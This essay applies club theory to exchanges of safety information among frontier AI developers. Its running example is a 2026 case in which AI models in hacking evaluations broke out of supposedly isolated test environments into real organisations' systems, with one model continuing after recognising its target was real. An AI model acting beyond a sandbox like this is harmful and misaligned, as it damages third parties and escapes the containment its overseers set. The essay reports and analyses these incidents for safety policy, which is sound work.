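# Club theory and exclusive exchanges of safety information

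## Public goods, club goods and exchanges of safety information

Club theory is the part of economics that deals with goods that a limited group shares and can keep everyone else from using, such as a members-only swimming pool. In 1965 the economist James Buchanan modelled how many members such a swimming pool should have and what each should pay. Firms in hazardous industries sometimes share information in a similar way, by pooling reports of accidents, flaws and attacks that only members may read. Such an arrangement is a safety exchange, and everything its members have contributed makes up its pool. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level, have run a small exchange since 2025 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

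### Four kinds of good

Economists sort goods into four kinds, according to whether they are rivalrous and whether they are excludable. A good is rivalrous if one person's use of it reduces the amount or quality left for others. It is excludable if the supplier can keep people from using it unless they have paid or gained admission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Paul Samuelson made rivalry central to the modern theory of public goods in 1954, and Richard Musgrave added excludability in 1959.

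| | Rivalrous | Not rivalrous, at least until crowded |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | A meal (private good) | A members' swimming pool (club good) |
| **Not excludable** | A fishery (common resource) | An unencrypted radio broadcast (public good) |

A diner uses up a meal, and the cook can refuse to serve it. Each boat's catch leaves fewer fish for the other boats, but nobody can easily close the sea. A broadcast can reach one more listener at no loss to the rest, and the station cannot choose who tunes in. A swimming pool is harder to classify. An attendant can turn strangers away, and twelve swimmers barely notice a thirteenth, but once the lanes fill up, each new member makes the swim a little worse for the others. Economists call this loss crowding, or congestion. Textbooks often class club goods as simply non-rivalrous, as does the table in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.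 Club theory proper begins at the number of users where crowding sets in and that description stops being true.

Neither property depends only on the good itself. A broadcaster with digital encryption can shut out anyone without a subscription, which analogue radio broadcasters could not do. Cars are excludable because locks are cheap and the police pursue car thieves. If locks became very expensive, or the state stopped prosecuting theft, cars would effectively stop being excludable. Excluding people takes money and law, and the amount needed varies from good to good.

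Free-riding means enjoying a good while leaving others to pay for it. When the supplier cannot exclude anyone, free-riding can prevent the good from being produced. Suppose a radio station costs 150 and two neighbours each value it at 100. Each gains 25 if they split the cost, but a neighbour gains 100 if the other pays for everything and loses 50 by paying alone. Each therefore does better by not paying, whatever the other does, and nobody builds the station.

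One way to prevent free riding is to exclude people who don't contribute. Another is a contract. Econlib's *Public Goods* describes how firms whose research benefits the rest of their industry may agree to pool their resources. A safety exchange is roughly this kind of contract, but it also excludes those who don't contribute.

### What safety information consists of

A fault discovered in July 2026 gives an example. Anthropic, a frontier developer, tests its models' hacking ability with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside testing firm, Irregular, provided the environment for some of these exercises. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), machines that should have been isolated from the internet had a live connection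 to it. The models had been told they were offline, so they mistook real systems for part of the exercise and broke into those of three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open connection before late July.

Any rival that used the same supplier had good reason to suspect the same fault, and several had it. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported Irregular's confirmation that the same security problems lay behind break-ins by Google's Gemini model and by other developers' models. In Google's case, as in one of Anthropic's, the made-up target had the same name as a real company. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google announced their parts of the problem separately, over seven weeks.

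This case includes most of the kinds of information that an exchange handles. An incident report records what went wrong, when, and who was harmed. A near-miss report records the same sort of failure without the harm, such as a test on a connected machine in which the model never strayed beyond the exercise. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that someone could exploit. In AI they include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. Threat indicators are traces that let others recognise an attack, such as a network address or a piece of malicious code. Anthropic gave the staff of a public software registry indicators of an attack by its own model, which had uploaded a malicious package to the registry.

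Test results are evidence of what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Fixes are changes a firm made, or wishes it had made. Anthropic's list of fixes includes checking every route to the internet before a test begins and watching the logs while it runs. Members of the Frontier Model Forum's exchange have so far shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols with one another, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

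Safety information is more like the broadcast than the meal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the idea of a steam engine, which any number of people can use at once, from a particular steam engine, which they cannot. Knowledge of a flaw is like the idea, because a second firm can learn of the flaw without reducing the first firm's ability to fix it. The knowledge is excludable only while the people who have it keep it secret.

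### How an exchange works, step by step

Finding a safety problem can be laborious. Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs to identify its three incidents, which involved six runs in total. It went looking only because OpenAI had disclosed, on 21 July, that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. The two companies' failures were different, since OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw while Anthropic's had used access that was already open. A report can evidently be very useful to a firm that does not have the fault it describes.

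The finder then decides whether to contribute what it knows. By this time it may well have repaired its own systems, so sharing would mostly benefit its rivals, while the finder would bear most of the drawbacks. Firms hold back because they fear regulatory penalties, legal liability and the loss of a competitive edge, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), and uncertainty over what the law allows them to share adds to their reluctance. They may still share in the hope of getting information back, but that hope is fragile because membership checks do not stop members from free riding by reading everything and contributing nothing.

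A firm can also contribute some of its information and withhold the rest. When Anthropic wrote for the public, it promised one lightly redacted transcript and held back the others for the time being, to protect the organisations that its models had broken into. A firm can probably share more with a few readers who have all signed the same rules.

Next, the exchange's staff verify the report, remove anything that would identify a victim, and send it to the members who need it. They also have to notice when several reports describe the same problem. The press covered the break-ins of 2026 as separate escapes by different models, but Constantin argues that they were largely the result of one misconfigured test environment, and that the lesson is more about managing suppliers than about what models can do. This goes a little too far, because Anthropic's three models behaved differently on the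 same kind of open connection. An older one carried on after recognising that its target was real, and the newest stopped. A careful checker would separate the fault in the test environment, which every customer of the supplier needs to know about, from the model's behaviour, which may be specific to one developer.

If an exchange's remit is vague, its members receive what the Frontier Model Forum calls "low-value noise", material without context or any indication of why it matters. An exchange can also restrict how members use the information they receive, as the Forum does by allowing only listed purposes, such as detecting threats, testing models and improving safeguards. The Forum designed its channel to comply with antitrust law, which limits what competitors such as its members may arrange in private.

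A report makes nobody safer until a reader searches for the same fault, repairs it, or stops work in the meantime, as Anthropic did when it halted all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Members may fail to act simply because nobody at the receiving firm has the job of reading the report. When members do act, they can add what they discover to the pool as a new report.

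In the case of the test machines, Irregular told the developers concerned in late July. By September, Sabin reported, it said it had dealt with all known problems on its side weeks before. Irregular did for its customers roughly what an exchange does for its members. A developer with a similar fault at another testing firm would have had no such notice and would have depended on public reports of Anthropic's trouble.

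### Sharing and compulsory reporting

Sharing among firms differs from a legal duty to report to an authority, though people often confuse the two. Firms share information with one another voluntarily and continuously, aiming to learn before something goes wrong. Compulsory reporting starts when an event meets a definition in law or regulation, and information then goes only from the firm to the authority, for oversight.

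Mandatory reporting and voluntary exchange also suit different kinds of information. Lawmakers who impose a duty to report have to set a threshold, and many near misses and odd signals will fall below it. The Frontier Model Forum considers voluntary channels better for these. It argues that a very broad duty would bury serious reports under trivial ones and make firms more guarded with each other. It also warns against exchanges in which taking part can itself trigger a duty to report, because members would then share less.

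Such duties would bind the Forum's members, so its preference for narrow ones should carry somewhat less weight. Its point about members growing guarded is still plausible, because a safety engineer who knows that a remark to a colleague at another company may trigger a regulatory deadline will clear it with a lawyer first. But the argument does not show that sharing could replace reporting. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations. Anthropic could at first reach only two of them, and neither had detected anything. The organisations were not AI developers, so a pool open only to developers would not have informed them. Looking after people in their position is a task for an authority or for the developer itself.

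### Why limit membership at all?

Once an exchange has pooled its information, copying it to one more firm costs almost nothing. Unlike an extra swimmer, who takes up room in the water, an extra reader leaves the other members' copies unchanged. If another firm would avoid even one small accident by reading the information, admitting it seems like pure gain, and a fee high enough to keep it out seems like pure waste. By this reasoning, everyone who could use the information should be a member and the price should be zero, which amounts to publishing it. Anthropic more or less did this with the fault in the test machines when it described the problem openly and urged other developers to run the same checks.

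Yet exchanges do keep firms out, and the Forum's began with only six companies. Free-riding is part of the reason, because finding and checking flaws costs money, and firms that can read the results for free have little reason to help pay. That justifies asking members to pay or contribute, but it doesn't justify turning away a firm that is willing to do both. Such a firm would bring its own findings and help pay the staff, so existing members ought to welcome it. A limit on numbers makes sense only if something other than the copies gets worse as the number of readers grows.

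## How cost sharing and crowding set the size of a club

Buchanan's article "An Economic Theory of Clubs" (1965) gave a rule for when a club, such as one that shares a swimming pool, should stop admitting members. Each new member reduces the others' share of the bill but makes the pool more crowded. The saving shrinks as the club grows, because a bill split twenty ways hardly changes when a twenty-first person joins, while the harm from added crowding usually doesn't shrink. The club should stop admitting people when the saving from one more member equals the harm from the added crowding.

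### Buchanan's quarrel with Samuelson

The rule came out of a long disagreement with Samuelson over who should pay for public goods. Samuelson's 1954 theory dealt with goods that everybody consumes together, such as national defence. He showed that a country should buy more of such a good until the last unit costs as much as all the citizens together would pay for it. This condition doesn't determine how to divide the bill, so Samuelson relied on a social welfare function, a formula that ranks possible distributions of wellbeing among the citizens.

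Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, traces the disagreement through Buchanan's letters and unpublished drafts. Buchanan objected that the ethical judgements of whoever wrote the formula would decide other people's taxes. He also thought no official could look up what each citizen would be willing to pay, because nobody can tell how much a household values clean air until it faces a real choice about paying for it.

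Buchanan preferred the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell's idea of asking people what they would contribute to a good and going ahead only if everyone agreed. Samuelson thought this hopeless, since each person gains by pretending to want the good less than he does. Buchanan accepted that people behave this way in large groups, where nobody expects his own conduct to influence anyone else's. He argued that in small groups people bargain, keep promises and sometimes act as they would like everyone to act. He still expected some cheating, so he wanted members to have the legal power to exclude cheats. He thought that flexible enough property law would let people provide almost anything through clubs, including lighthouses and vaccines. He called his theory of clubs "a theory of optimal exclusion, as well as one of inclusion". A handful of firms whose safety staff know one another is the kind of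 group he had in mind, which is a good reason to try his theory on safety exchanges.

### The model and its two conditions

Buchanan made several simplifying assumptions to get an exact answer. All members have the same tastes and income, and each uses the whole of the good. Keeping outsiders out costs nothing. Members split the bill equally, which Buchanan said he assumed only for convenience. People can also set up as many clubs as they like, so anyone turned away from one can join another just like it. Because this leaves nobody outside, Buchanan needed to consider only what is best for a typical member.

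Members of a swimming club have to decide how big a pool to build and how many people should share it. The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* explains that these decisions depend on each other, because a larger pool comfortably holds more swimmers and a larger membership needs a larger pool.

Let s be the number of members, X the size of the good and C its total cost, so that each member pays C/s. Write b for the most that a member would pay for one more unit of X, and k for what that unit adds to the total cost. Write d for the most that a member would pay to avoid having one more person in the club. The members have chosen well when two equations hold at the same time:

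- Provision condition: b = k/s
- Membership condition: d = C/s²

Under the provision condition, another metre of pool is worth as much to each member (b) as that member's share of its cost (k/s). Multiplying both sides by the number of members, s, gives s × b = k, which is Samuelson's rule applied to the club's members instead of the whole country.

In the membership condition, d measures crowding, and C/s² is approximately the amount by which each member's share falls when one more person joins a large club. In a small club, the exact saving is the difference between C/s and C/(s + 1). Existing members gain by letting someone in as long as the saving is larger than the crowding. At first d may even be negative, since a concert is less enjoyable with only nine people in the audience, and then members benefit from both a newcomer's company and the lower share.

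Both b and d change with X and with s, so the members have to solve the two equations together. Buchanan solved them with a graph, in which one curve showed the best number of members for each size of pool and another showed the best size of pool for each number of members. The best club lay where the curves crossed.

### A shared testing facility

Suppose some chemical firms share a blast chamber for testing safety valves. The chamber costs 3600 a year, however many firms use it. It would be worth 2000 a year to a firm that never had to wait, but each member, including the firm itself, lengthens the queue and reduces every member's benefit by 100. If s members split the cost equally, each firm's net gain is 2000 − 100s − 3600/s.

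| Members | Lost to waiting, each | Share of cost, each | Net gain, each | Net gain, all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 1800 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 400 | 900 | 700 | 2800 |
| 5 | 500 | 720 | 780 | 3900 |
| 6 | 600 | 600 | 800 | 4800 |
| 7 | 700 | 514 | 786 | 5500 |
| 10 | 1000 | 360 | 640 | 6400 |
| 12 | 1200 | 300 | 500 | 6000 |

A sixth member saves each of the other five 120 and costs them 100 each in longer waits. A seventh would still cost each of the others 100 but save them only 86, so the best size is six. The membership condition gives the same answer, because 100 = 3600/s² when s is 6. For any chamber of this kind, the best number of members is the square root of the ratio of the fixed cost to the crowding cost each member adds. If the chamber cost only 1600, the best club would shrink to four, because firms would save less by sharing it and so have less reason to put up with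 a queue.

Ten firms sharing one chamber would gain 640 each. If they split into two clubs of five, they would gain 780 each, even though they would pay for two chambers.

If nobody had to wait, the net gain would be 2000 − 3600/s, which is 1400 with six members, 1640 with ten and 1964 with a hundred. The gain rises with each new member, so the club has no best size, and the members should admit any firm that will pay its share. The same would be true of a pool of information if adding readers did no harm.

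### When the members can build more

The chamber's fixed size matters in this example. Suppose the firms can put several chambers on one site at 3600 each, and waiting times depend on the number of firms per chamber. Twelve firms with two chambers then wait exactly as long as six firms with one. Each pays 600 and gains 800, as before, and eighteen firms with three chambers do equally well. The best arrangement is six firms per chamber, but the club could have any multiple of six members.

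*Clubland Revisited*, a working paper from the Institut des Sciences Economiques in Louvain, examines cases like this one. Where benefits and costs per head depend only on the ratio of members to facilities, Buchanan's two curves coincide, and every point on them is equally good. Sometimes members also value a large site for its own sake, perhaps because it lets them test bigger equipment. Then, unless building costs per unit rise steeply enough, the gain per member keeps growing with the size of the club, so there is no best size. A best size is more likely to exist where members dislike a large membership in itself, for instance because each of them has less say.

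The paper concludes that for many shared goods that become crowded, the largest possible membership is still better than any arrangement that excludes people, provided that members can freely vary the amount of the good. So crowding alone is a weak argument for a small club. Defenders of a small club also need to explain why its members cannot provide more of the good.

### McGuire's version

In 1974 the economist Martin McGuire rewrote the model so that crowding raised the club's costs rather than reducing members' enjoyment. Each new member makes the good more expensive to supply at a given standard, as extra residents do for a town's fire service. If m is what one more member adds to the total cost, the membership condition becomes m = C/s. The club should admit people until a newcomer adds as much to the total cost as the average cost per member. The average is lowest at that size because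 each earlier newcomer costs less than the average and brings it down.

When waiting for the blast chamber is counted as a cost, the total cost for a club of s firms is 3600 + 100s². With six members, the average cost per firm and the marginal cost of a member are both 1200, which confirms that six is the best size. Half of that marginal cost is the firm's own waiting, and the other half is the delay it causes the other members. This second 600 equals the firm's share of the chamber's fixed cost of 3600, which is why a charge for crowding can sometimes pay for a whole facility.

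McGuire's form suits local government, where a treasurer can look up the cost per resident but can hardly measure how much people dislike a crowded library. It also gave a mathematical basis to Charles Tiebout's 1956 idea that families sort themselves by moving to the town whose taxes and services they like best. According to Marciano, Buchanan was not persuaded by Tiebout and disagreed with his reliance on people's willingness to move.

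### Stable clubs and leftover firms

A set of clubs is stable if no group of members, from one club or several, could leave to form their own club and all be better off. Economists call the set of stable arrangements the core. Twelve firms in two clubs of six are stable because each firm already has 800, the highest average any club can offer. Identical members can always be divided into stable clubs in this way when their number is a multiple of the best club size.

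Ten firms reach their largest possible total, 7800, by forming two clubs of five. This arrangement is not stable, because any six of the firms could form a club and get 800 each, leaving the other four with 700 each. If every club has to split its costs equally, the split into six and four is stable. But if shares can vary, the four could attract two of the six by offering them 810 each, and still get 795 each themselves. The four firms left out could then do the same, and no arrangement of the ten is safe from every such offer.

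With seven firms and one chamber, the six members would rather keep the seventh firm out, because admitting it would cost each of them 14. The seventh would gain 786 by joining, whereas it would lose 1700 a year by building its own chamber. All seven together gain 5500 if it joins and 4800 if it does not. If there can be only one chamber, the firms' total gain keeps rising until there are ten members, though the members themselves would choose to stop at six. Buchanan's model avoids this conflict between members and outsiders by assuming that people can copy a club and that the best size divides the population exactly. The conflict is likely to be common in an industry with only a few firms.

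### Members who differ, and members who bring gains

Firms also differ in how much they mind waiting. If longer queues cost an impatient firm 225 per member, it would want a club of four. A firm that lost only 25 per member would want a club of twelve, and a club of six would suit neither. *Clubland Revisited* describes two golfers who would also disagree about club size, because one wants a clear fairway while the other plays on his doctor's advice and mainly wants company in the bar.

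McGuire concluded that clubs should keep different kinds of people apart. This follows from assuming that every member uses the whole of the good, which is not true of most clubs. A commuter who crosses a toll bridge twice a day can share it with someone who crosses it twice a year if each pays per crossing. In later models that let members use different amounts, mixed clubs can be efficient.

Some people benefit a club's other members more than they crowd them, so a learned society might sensibly pay a famous scholar to join. Nearly everyone who joins a telephone network brings a net benefit, because each new subscriber gives all the others one more person to call. But too many subscribers can overload the exchanges. Economists who treated the telephone system as a club in the 1970s had to count both effects, and they found that the best membership was far larger than crowding alone would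 justify.

If the firms sharing the blast chamber also compared their test results, and each member's results were worth 75 to every member, a newcomer would impose a net loss of only 25 on each firm. The best club would then have twelve members, each gaining 1400. If the results were worth more than 100, the club would again have no best size. In a safety exchange, only members who contribute reports add value for the others, as telephone subscribers do.

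### Do people form clubs of the right size?

For decades economists studied these questions almost entirely through theory. *Social Poker* (Crosson, Orbell and Arrow, 2004) was among the first laboratory tests. It examined whether people, left to themselves, would divide into the clubs that were best for each of them and for the group. One version of the game had a single round, a second had four rounds so that players could learn, and a third had four rounds and paid a small guaranteed sum to anyone who did not get into a club. Once a club had formed, its members could keep to the agreed shares or take more.

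In all three versions, players often formed clubs that were too large for the good of both the members and the whole group. In the four-round game without the guarantee, clubs became more likely to include unnecessary members as the rounds went on. Few players took more than their agreed share, but this happened more often in larger clubs and further reduced total earnings.

Crosson's earlier dissertation, *Exclusive group formation as a collective action problem*, suggests that players put up with crowding when the people they would otherwise have shut out had no other way of getting the good. The players seem to have felt some responsibility for those people, and they limited the harm from crowding by promising one another not to overuse the good. Company lawyers may feel less of that responsibility than participants in an experiment, so the result does not carry over directly. Still, a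 developer that cannot get safety information anywhere else would have a strong case for admission, and members may find it hard to refuse.

In *Coming and going*, Ahn, Isaac and Salmon (2009) had people form groups around a good that could become crowded, under three different rules for entering and leaving. Where the rules restricted entry, groups came closer to the best size and suffered less from crowding. Their members also contributed more than members of other groups of the same size. So the theory's predictions probably depend a good deal on whether existing members control entry.

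### Assumptions that an information exchange breaks

Theorists have relaxed many of Buchanan's assumptions since 1965. A survey by Sandler and Tschirhart (1997), in *Club theory*, covers models with members who differ, costly transactions, uncertain use and members who know things that others do not. A safety exchange needs most of these repairs at once, because it breaks the original model in at least eight places:

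- Buchanan's members crowd one another by using the good, but readers of a report do not.
- His members decide how much of the good to buy. An exchange's pool consists of whatever its members contribute, so its size depends on who they are and how candid they choose to be.
- His members are identical, and one member's success does not hurt another. Frontier AI developers know different things and compete for the same customers.
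- He took exclusion to be free. Nobody can carry off a swimming pool, but an employee can forward a report in seconds.
- His members face one bill and split it equally. In an exchange much of the cost is probably the legal and commercial risk of admitting to a fault, and it falls on whichever firm contributes the report.
- He assumed that people could set up another club just like the first. Twelve firms lose nothing by dividing into two groups of six with a blast chamber each. Two exchanges of six would each be missing the other's reports, and there may not be enough frontier developers to fill a second one.
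- His members know what the good is worth to them before they join. A firm can inspect a pool before paying for it, but it can't judge a report that it hasn't read.
- In his model, what happens inside a club makes no difference to anyone outside. When a developer misses a warning, the harm may fall on strangers, as it did on the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into.

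## What becomes crowded when information is shared

The economist Todd Sandler, who has written about clubs since the 1970s, holds that excludability alone does not make something a club good. His example is pay-per-view television. A broadcaster can refuse anyone who hasn't paid, but one more household watching a match does not worsen anyone else's picture. If the price is 20, a household willing to pay only 5 misses the match, and nobody gains from its absence. Sandler therefore regards exclusion from such goods as inefficient.

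His objection seems right about safety information itself, since an extra reader takes nothing from anyone else's copy. But members of an exchange also depend on staff who check the reports and on one another's frankness and discretion, and a larger membership can strain all of these. Only this kind of strain counts as crowding in the membership condition.

### Time spent reading and checking

Every report takes up its readers' time. Suppose each member of an exchange sends two reports a month, and every other member needs an hour to read each one and compare it with its own systems. With six members, each spends ten hours a month on the others' reports. With thirty members, each spends 58 hours, for a total of 1,740 hours across the exchange.

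The extra hours come from the added reports rather than the added readers, so this only looks like crowding. If the 24 newcomers had read reports but sent none, the original six would still spend ten hours each. The exchange can also reduce the load without turning anyone away. If its staff spend an hour on each of the sixty reports and pass on only the ten that matter, the staff spend 60 hours and the members spend at most 300 in total.

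Extra readers take up some of a contributor's time when they send questions, but probably not much, because the contributor can usually answer once for everybody.

Warnings can go unused even when they are public. Thieves stole card data from the American retailer Target in 2013, and the press widely discussed the broad outline of the attack. Weiss (2015) points out in *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* that Home Depot, another retailer, later suffered a similar attack, which also came through a supplier with poor security. He adds that shared information may not be relevant to the firm that receives it, or may be hard to use. A firm often can't tell which reports have these problems until it has spent time on them.

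### Noise, and the record of a government exchange

A useless report can take more work to handle than a useful one, because a false alarm sends people looking for a problem that isn't there. The Frontier Model Forum warns of this "low-value noise". Security researchers have measured it in the detection rules they share, which are short patterns for recognising malicious files. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) examined 14,595 such rules, each of which had spread to at least three collections. Some ran quickly but were so vague that they set off 372 false alarms. Others were both slow and vague and set off 1,337, and almost none of their alerts were genuine. The copies were also a median of 4.2 years behind current versions.

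Ten authors wrote the rules behind 80% of all adoptions. Users evidently cope with the large supply of rules by relying on a few authors, but the bad rules stayed in circulation. Nobody has much reason to remove a bad rule when the harm falls on whoever copies it next.

The most complete record of an actual exchange covers Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency set up in 2016. It passes machine-readable threat indicators between government agencies, companies and foreign partners in real time. The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) audits it every two years. The figures below come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), and the last column is one figure divided by the other.

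| Year | Participants | Indicators shared (millions) | Indicators per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 | 17,000 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 | 40,000 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 | 66,000 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 | 6,000 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 | 12,000 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 | 98,000 |

Between 2020 and 2021 the programme lost half its participants, but the volume of shared indicators fell by only 18%. Between 2023 and 2024 participation rose by a fifth and volume rose almost tenfold. Most of that increase came from a single company, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March 2024 and passed on its own customers' data. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies. Volume had collapsed in 2022 mainly because one federal agency, which had been sharing about nine million indicators, left. The number of participants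 was therefore a poor guide to how much information they had to process.

The programme was growing in 2017 and 2018, but DHS OIG (2020) reviewed those years and concluded that the quality of the information needed to improve. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) reached much the same conclusion. Participants told its auditors that most indicators came with too little context to act on. Some indicators pointed to harmless addresses, and some came from participants who had passed on suspected malware without confirming it. Federal agencies could filter out part of this noise, but other participants sometimes lacked the tools or expertise to do so. The noise therefore probably burdens small firms more than large ones.

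These interviews are weak evidence. The 2022 audit drew on eight organisations. For the 2025 audit, the inspectors approached 135 participants and heard from ten. All ten were private and called the service useful. People who still use a service and answer a survey about it are likely to think better of it than those who have left.

The agency extended a list of known harmless indicators so that the system would stop sending them out, and in 2022 it added a score for how well other evidence supported each indicator. Neither remedy involved refusing members.

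### Loss of candour

People tend to be franker with a small audience than with a large one, and a firm that admits a mistake has more to lose than most speakers. It may fear regulators and rivals, and Weiss notes that a company that has suffered an attack may also keep quiet in case its sales or share price fall.

A firm that becomes guarded may stop reporting or report too vaguely to be useful, so the pool of information can shrink as membership grows. Suppose six firms each share 80% of what they know, which gives a pool of 4.8 firms' knowledge. If twelve members would each share 50%, the pool grows to 6, but if thirty would each share only 10%, it falls to 3. A new member enlarges the pool only if it contributes more than its presence leads the others to withhold.

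Some of the agencies that the auditors interviewed in 2022 were reluctant to share information outside certain "communities". They would share with American companies, for example, but worried about recipients abroad. The agency that withdrew its nine million indicators did so over unspecified security concerns, according to the news site The Record. In both cases, who received the information or how secure the system was probably mattered more than the number of recipients. A group of six may stay just as candid after admitting a seventh member whom everyone trusts, but may stop sharing if that member has passed information to a journalist.

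Some of the noise may result from the wide audience, because an exchange with hundreds of readers has to leave out more than one with six. Analysts remove the sensitive parts of a classified finding before putting it into Automated Indicator Sharing, and the background that explains the finding can remain classified. Participants may then receive a suspicious address without being told why it is suspicious. The same agency also sent classified indicators to accredited security providers through a much narrower channel, which carried 13,163 indicators in 2020, against 12 million in the open one. DHS OIG blamed the missing context mainly on limited software and too few staff, so the size of the audience is only part of the explanation.

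Candour also depends on the law. The US statute behind Automated Indicator Sharing protects firms from some legal liability when they share threat information. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap measure keeps those protections in place only until 11 December 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035. If the protections lapse, members of even a very small exchange may say less.

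### The risk of a leak

Every member that holds the pool is one more place from which it can escape. Let q be the chance that a given member leaks something from the pool in a given year, and let n be the number of members. If members leak independently of one another, the chance that nobody leaks is (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − q)^n

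If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking information in a given year, an exchange with 6 members has a 5.9% chance of at least one leak that year, and one with 30 members has a 26% chance. The 6-member exchange also has a 26% chance of a leak over five years, because both cases involve 30 member-years.

Each newcomer adds slightly less risk than the last, since someone else may already have leaked. If q is 1%, a seventh member adds 0.94 percentage points and a thirty-first adds 0.74. The decline is much steeper with careless members. If q is 10%, the chance of a leak is 47% with six members and 96% with thirty, and a thirty-first adds only 0.4 points. Secrecy is therefore a good reason for an exchange with discreet members to stay small. An exchange that will almost certainly leak gains little secrecy by refusing a newcomer, and would do better to tighten its rules or stop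 pooling secrets.

The formula leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- Members do not always leak independently. If they all store reports with one supplier, a break-in there exposes the pool once, however many of them there are.
- The chance differs between firms. A company that lets two thousand employees read the pool is a greater risk than one that lets in ten.
- Not every leak does the same harm. An attacker who obtains a working jailbreak can use it at once. A flaw that every developer has already repaired is worth little to an attacker, and if the news reaches a developer that has not repaired it, the leak may even do some good.

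The chance that a report leaks depends more on how many members receive it than on how many belong to the exchange. If an exchange has thirty members but sends a report only to the six that need it, the report has the same 5.9% chance of leaking as it would in an exchange of six. The staff then have to know which members need each report, which is difficult when nobody yet knows which firms share a fault.

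### Loss of competitive advantage

Some information loses value as more people act on it. In 1986 the economists Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer modelled a seller of financial information whose customers use it to trade shares. When informed traders buy, they push the price up, and anyone watching the price learns part of what they know. The seller can therefore earn more by selling each customer a less accurate version with different errors, so that the errors cancel out in the market and others learn less from the price.

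*Information Sale and Competition* (Bimpikis, Crapis and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2019) found that whether a seller of market forecasts should supply a whole industry depends on how the customers compete. If ice-cream makers have to decide on Thursday how much to make for the weekend, a firm that alone knows the weekend will be hot makes more and sells it at a good price. If every firm knows, they all make more and the price falls, so each extra buyer of the forecast reduces what the others would pay for it. But if the firms compete by setting prices, a firm that expects high demand can raise its price more safely when its rivals are raising theirs. The forecast is then worth more to each firm when the others have it too, and the seller does best to sell its most accurate version to everyone.

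The model measures the strength of competition by how much a firm wants to cut its output when the average firm produces one more unit. If the seller's forecast is twice as precise as what each firm already knows, the seller should supply every firm as long as that cut is three units or less. At ten units, its best choices include selling the full forecast to only 30% of firms or a less precise version to a larger share. Either earns about 41% more than selling the full forecast to every firm. At twenty units, the gain is 120%. If firms can infer a forecast from their competitors' behaviour, the seller has even more reason to limit what it sells.

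In these models the seller doesn't compete with its customers, but members of a safety exchange often compete with each other. *Selling Information in Games with Externalities* (Falconer, Ratha and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where the seller and buyer are rivals. Two firms each have to guess which of two things is true, such as which product customers will want. A firm earns 1 if it guesses right and loses τ if its rival guesses right. One of the firms is about to learn the answer and can sell it to the other.

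Suppose the buyer and seller both think the buyer has a 60% chance of guessing right unaided. The answer would raise that to 100%, so it is worth 0.4 to the buyer and costs the seller 0.4τ, where τ measures how strongly the two compete. A sale is possible only if τ is below 1. If the seller privately thinks the buyer has only a 20% chance of being right, it expects to lose 0.8τ by sharing the answer. The buyer still values the answer at 0.4, so a sale is possible only if τ is below 0.5. If competition is fierce enough, the seller does best to sell nothing. Without payment it would share nothing, since sharing only costs it money.

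Unlike a forecast, a fix for a shared hazard can keep its full value when others have it. When Anthropic closed an open internet connection on its test machines, the repair was worth just as much to Anthropic whether or not Google had made the same one. A firm may even gain from making its rivals safer. Suppose a rival has a 10% chance each year of an accident that the firm knows how to prevent. The accident would bring the firm 300 worth of the rival's customers, but it would also cost the firm 400 because lawmakers would tighten the rules for the whole industry and the public would trust the industry less. If the firm shares the fix, it gives up an expected 30 a year in new customers and avoids an expected loss of 40, so it gains 10 even if the rival pays nothing.

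If the accident would harm the firm by only 100, through rules and lost trust, sharing would cost it 20 a year. The rival would still gain 100, so it could easily pay the firm enough to share. In Falconer and colleagues' model, the two could fail to agree only if the rival's accident were worth more to the firm than it would cost the rival, which is possible but unusual. Where an accident mainly hurts strangers, however, the rival may undervalue the fix, and the firms may not share it even though society would gain.

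Not all safety information is of this kind. Weiss observes that a firm sharing security information with a competitor can give away lessons it learned at great expense, and a developer that easily learns how to make its next model safe may release it sooner. Test results can reveal how capable an unreleased model is. Even a fix may become less valuable to each developer that has it as it spreads, if attackers who find one developer's model protected move on to another's. In these cases, existing members lose something with each rival that joins the exchange.

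### Which costs justify a limit on membership

A newcomer usually reads the existing members' reports and sends its own. Comparing a new member that only reads with an existing member that sends one more report shows which burdens come from the newcomer's presence.

| Cost | Another reader that sends nothing | Another report from an existing member |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and checking | Almost unchanged | Rises |
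| Noise | Unchanged, unless reports lose their context to suit a wider audience | Rises if nobody filters it |
| Loss of candour | Rises, especially with distrusted readers | Unchanged |
| Leaks | The chance of a leak rises | The harm from a leak rises |
| Lost competitive advantage | Rises if the reader is a rival | Rises if the report is commercially useful |

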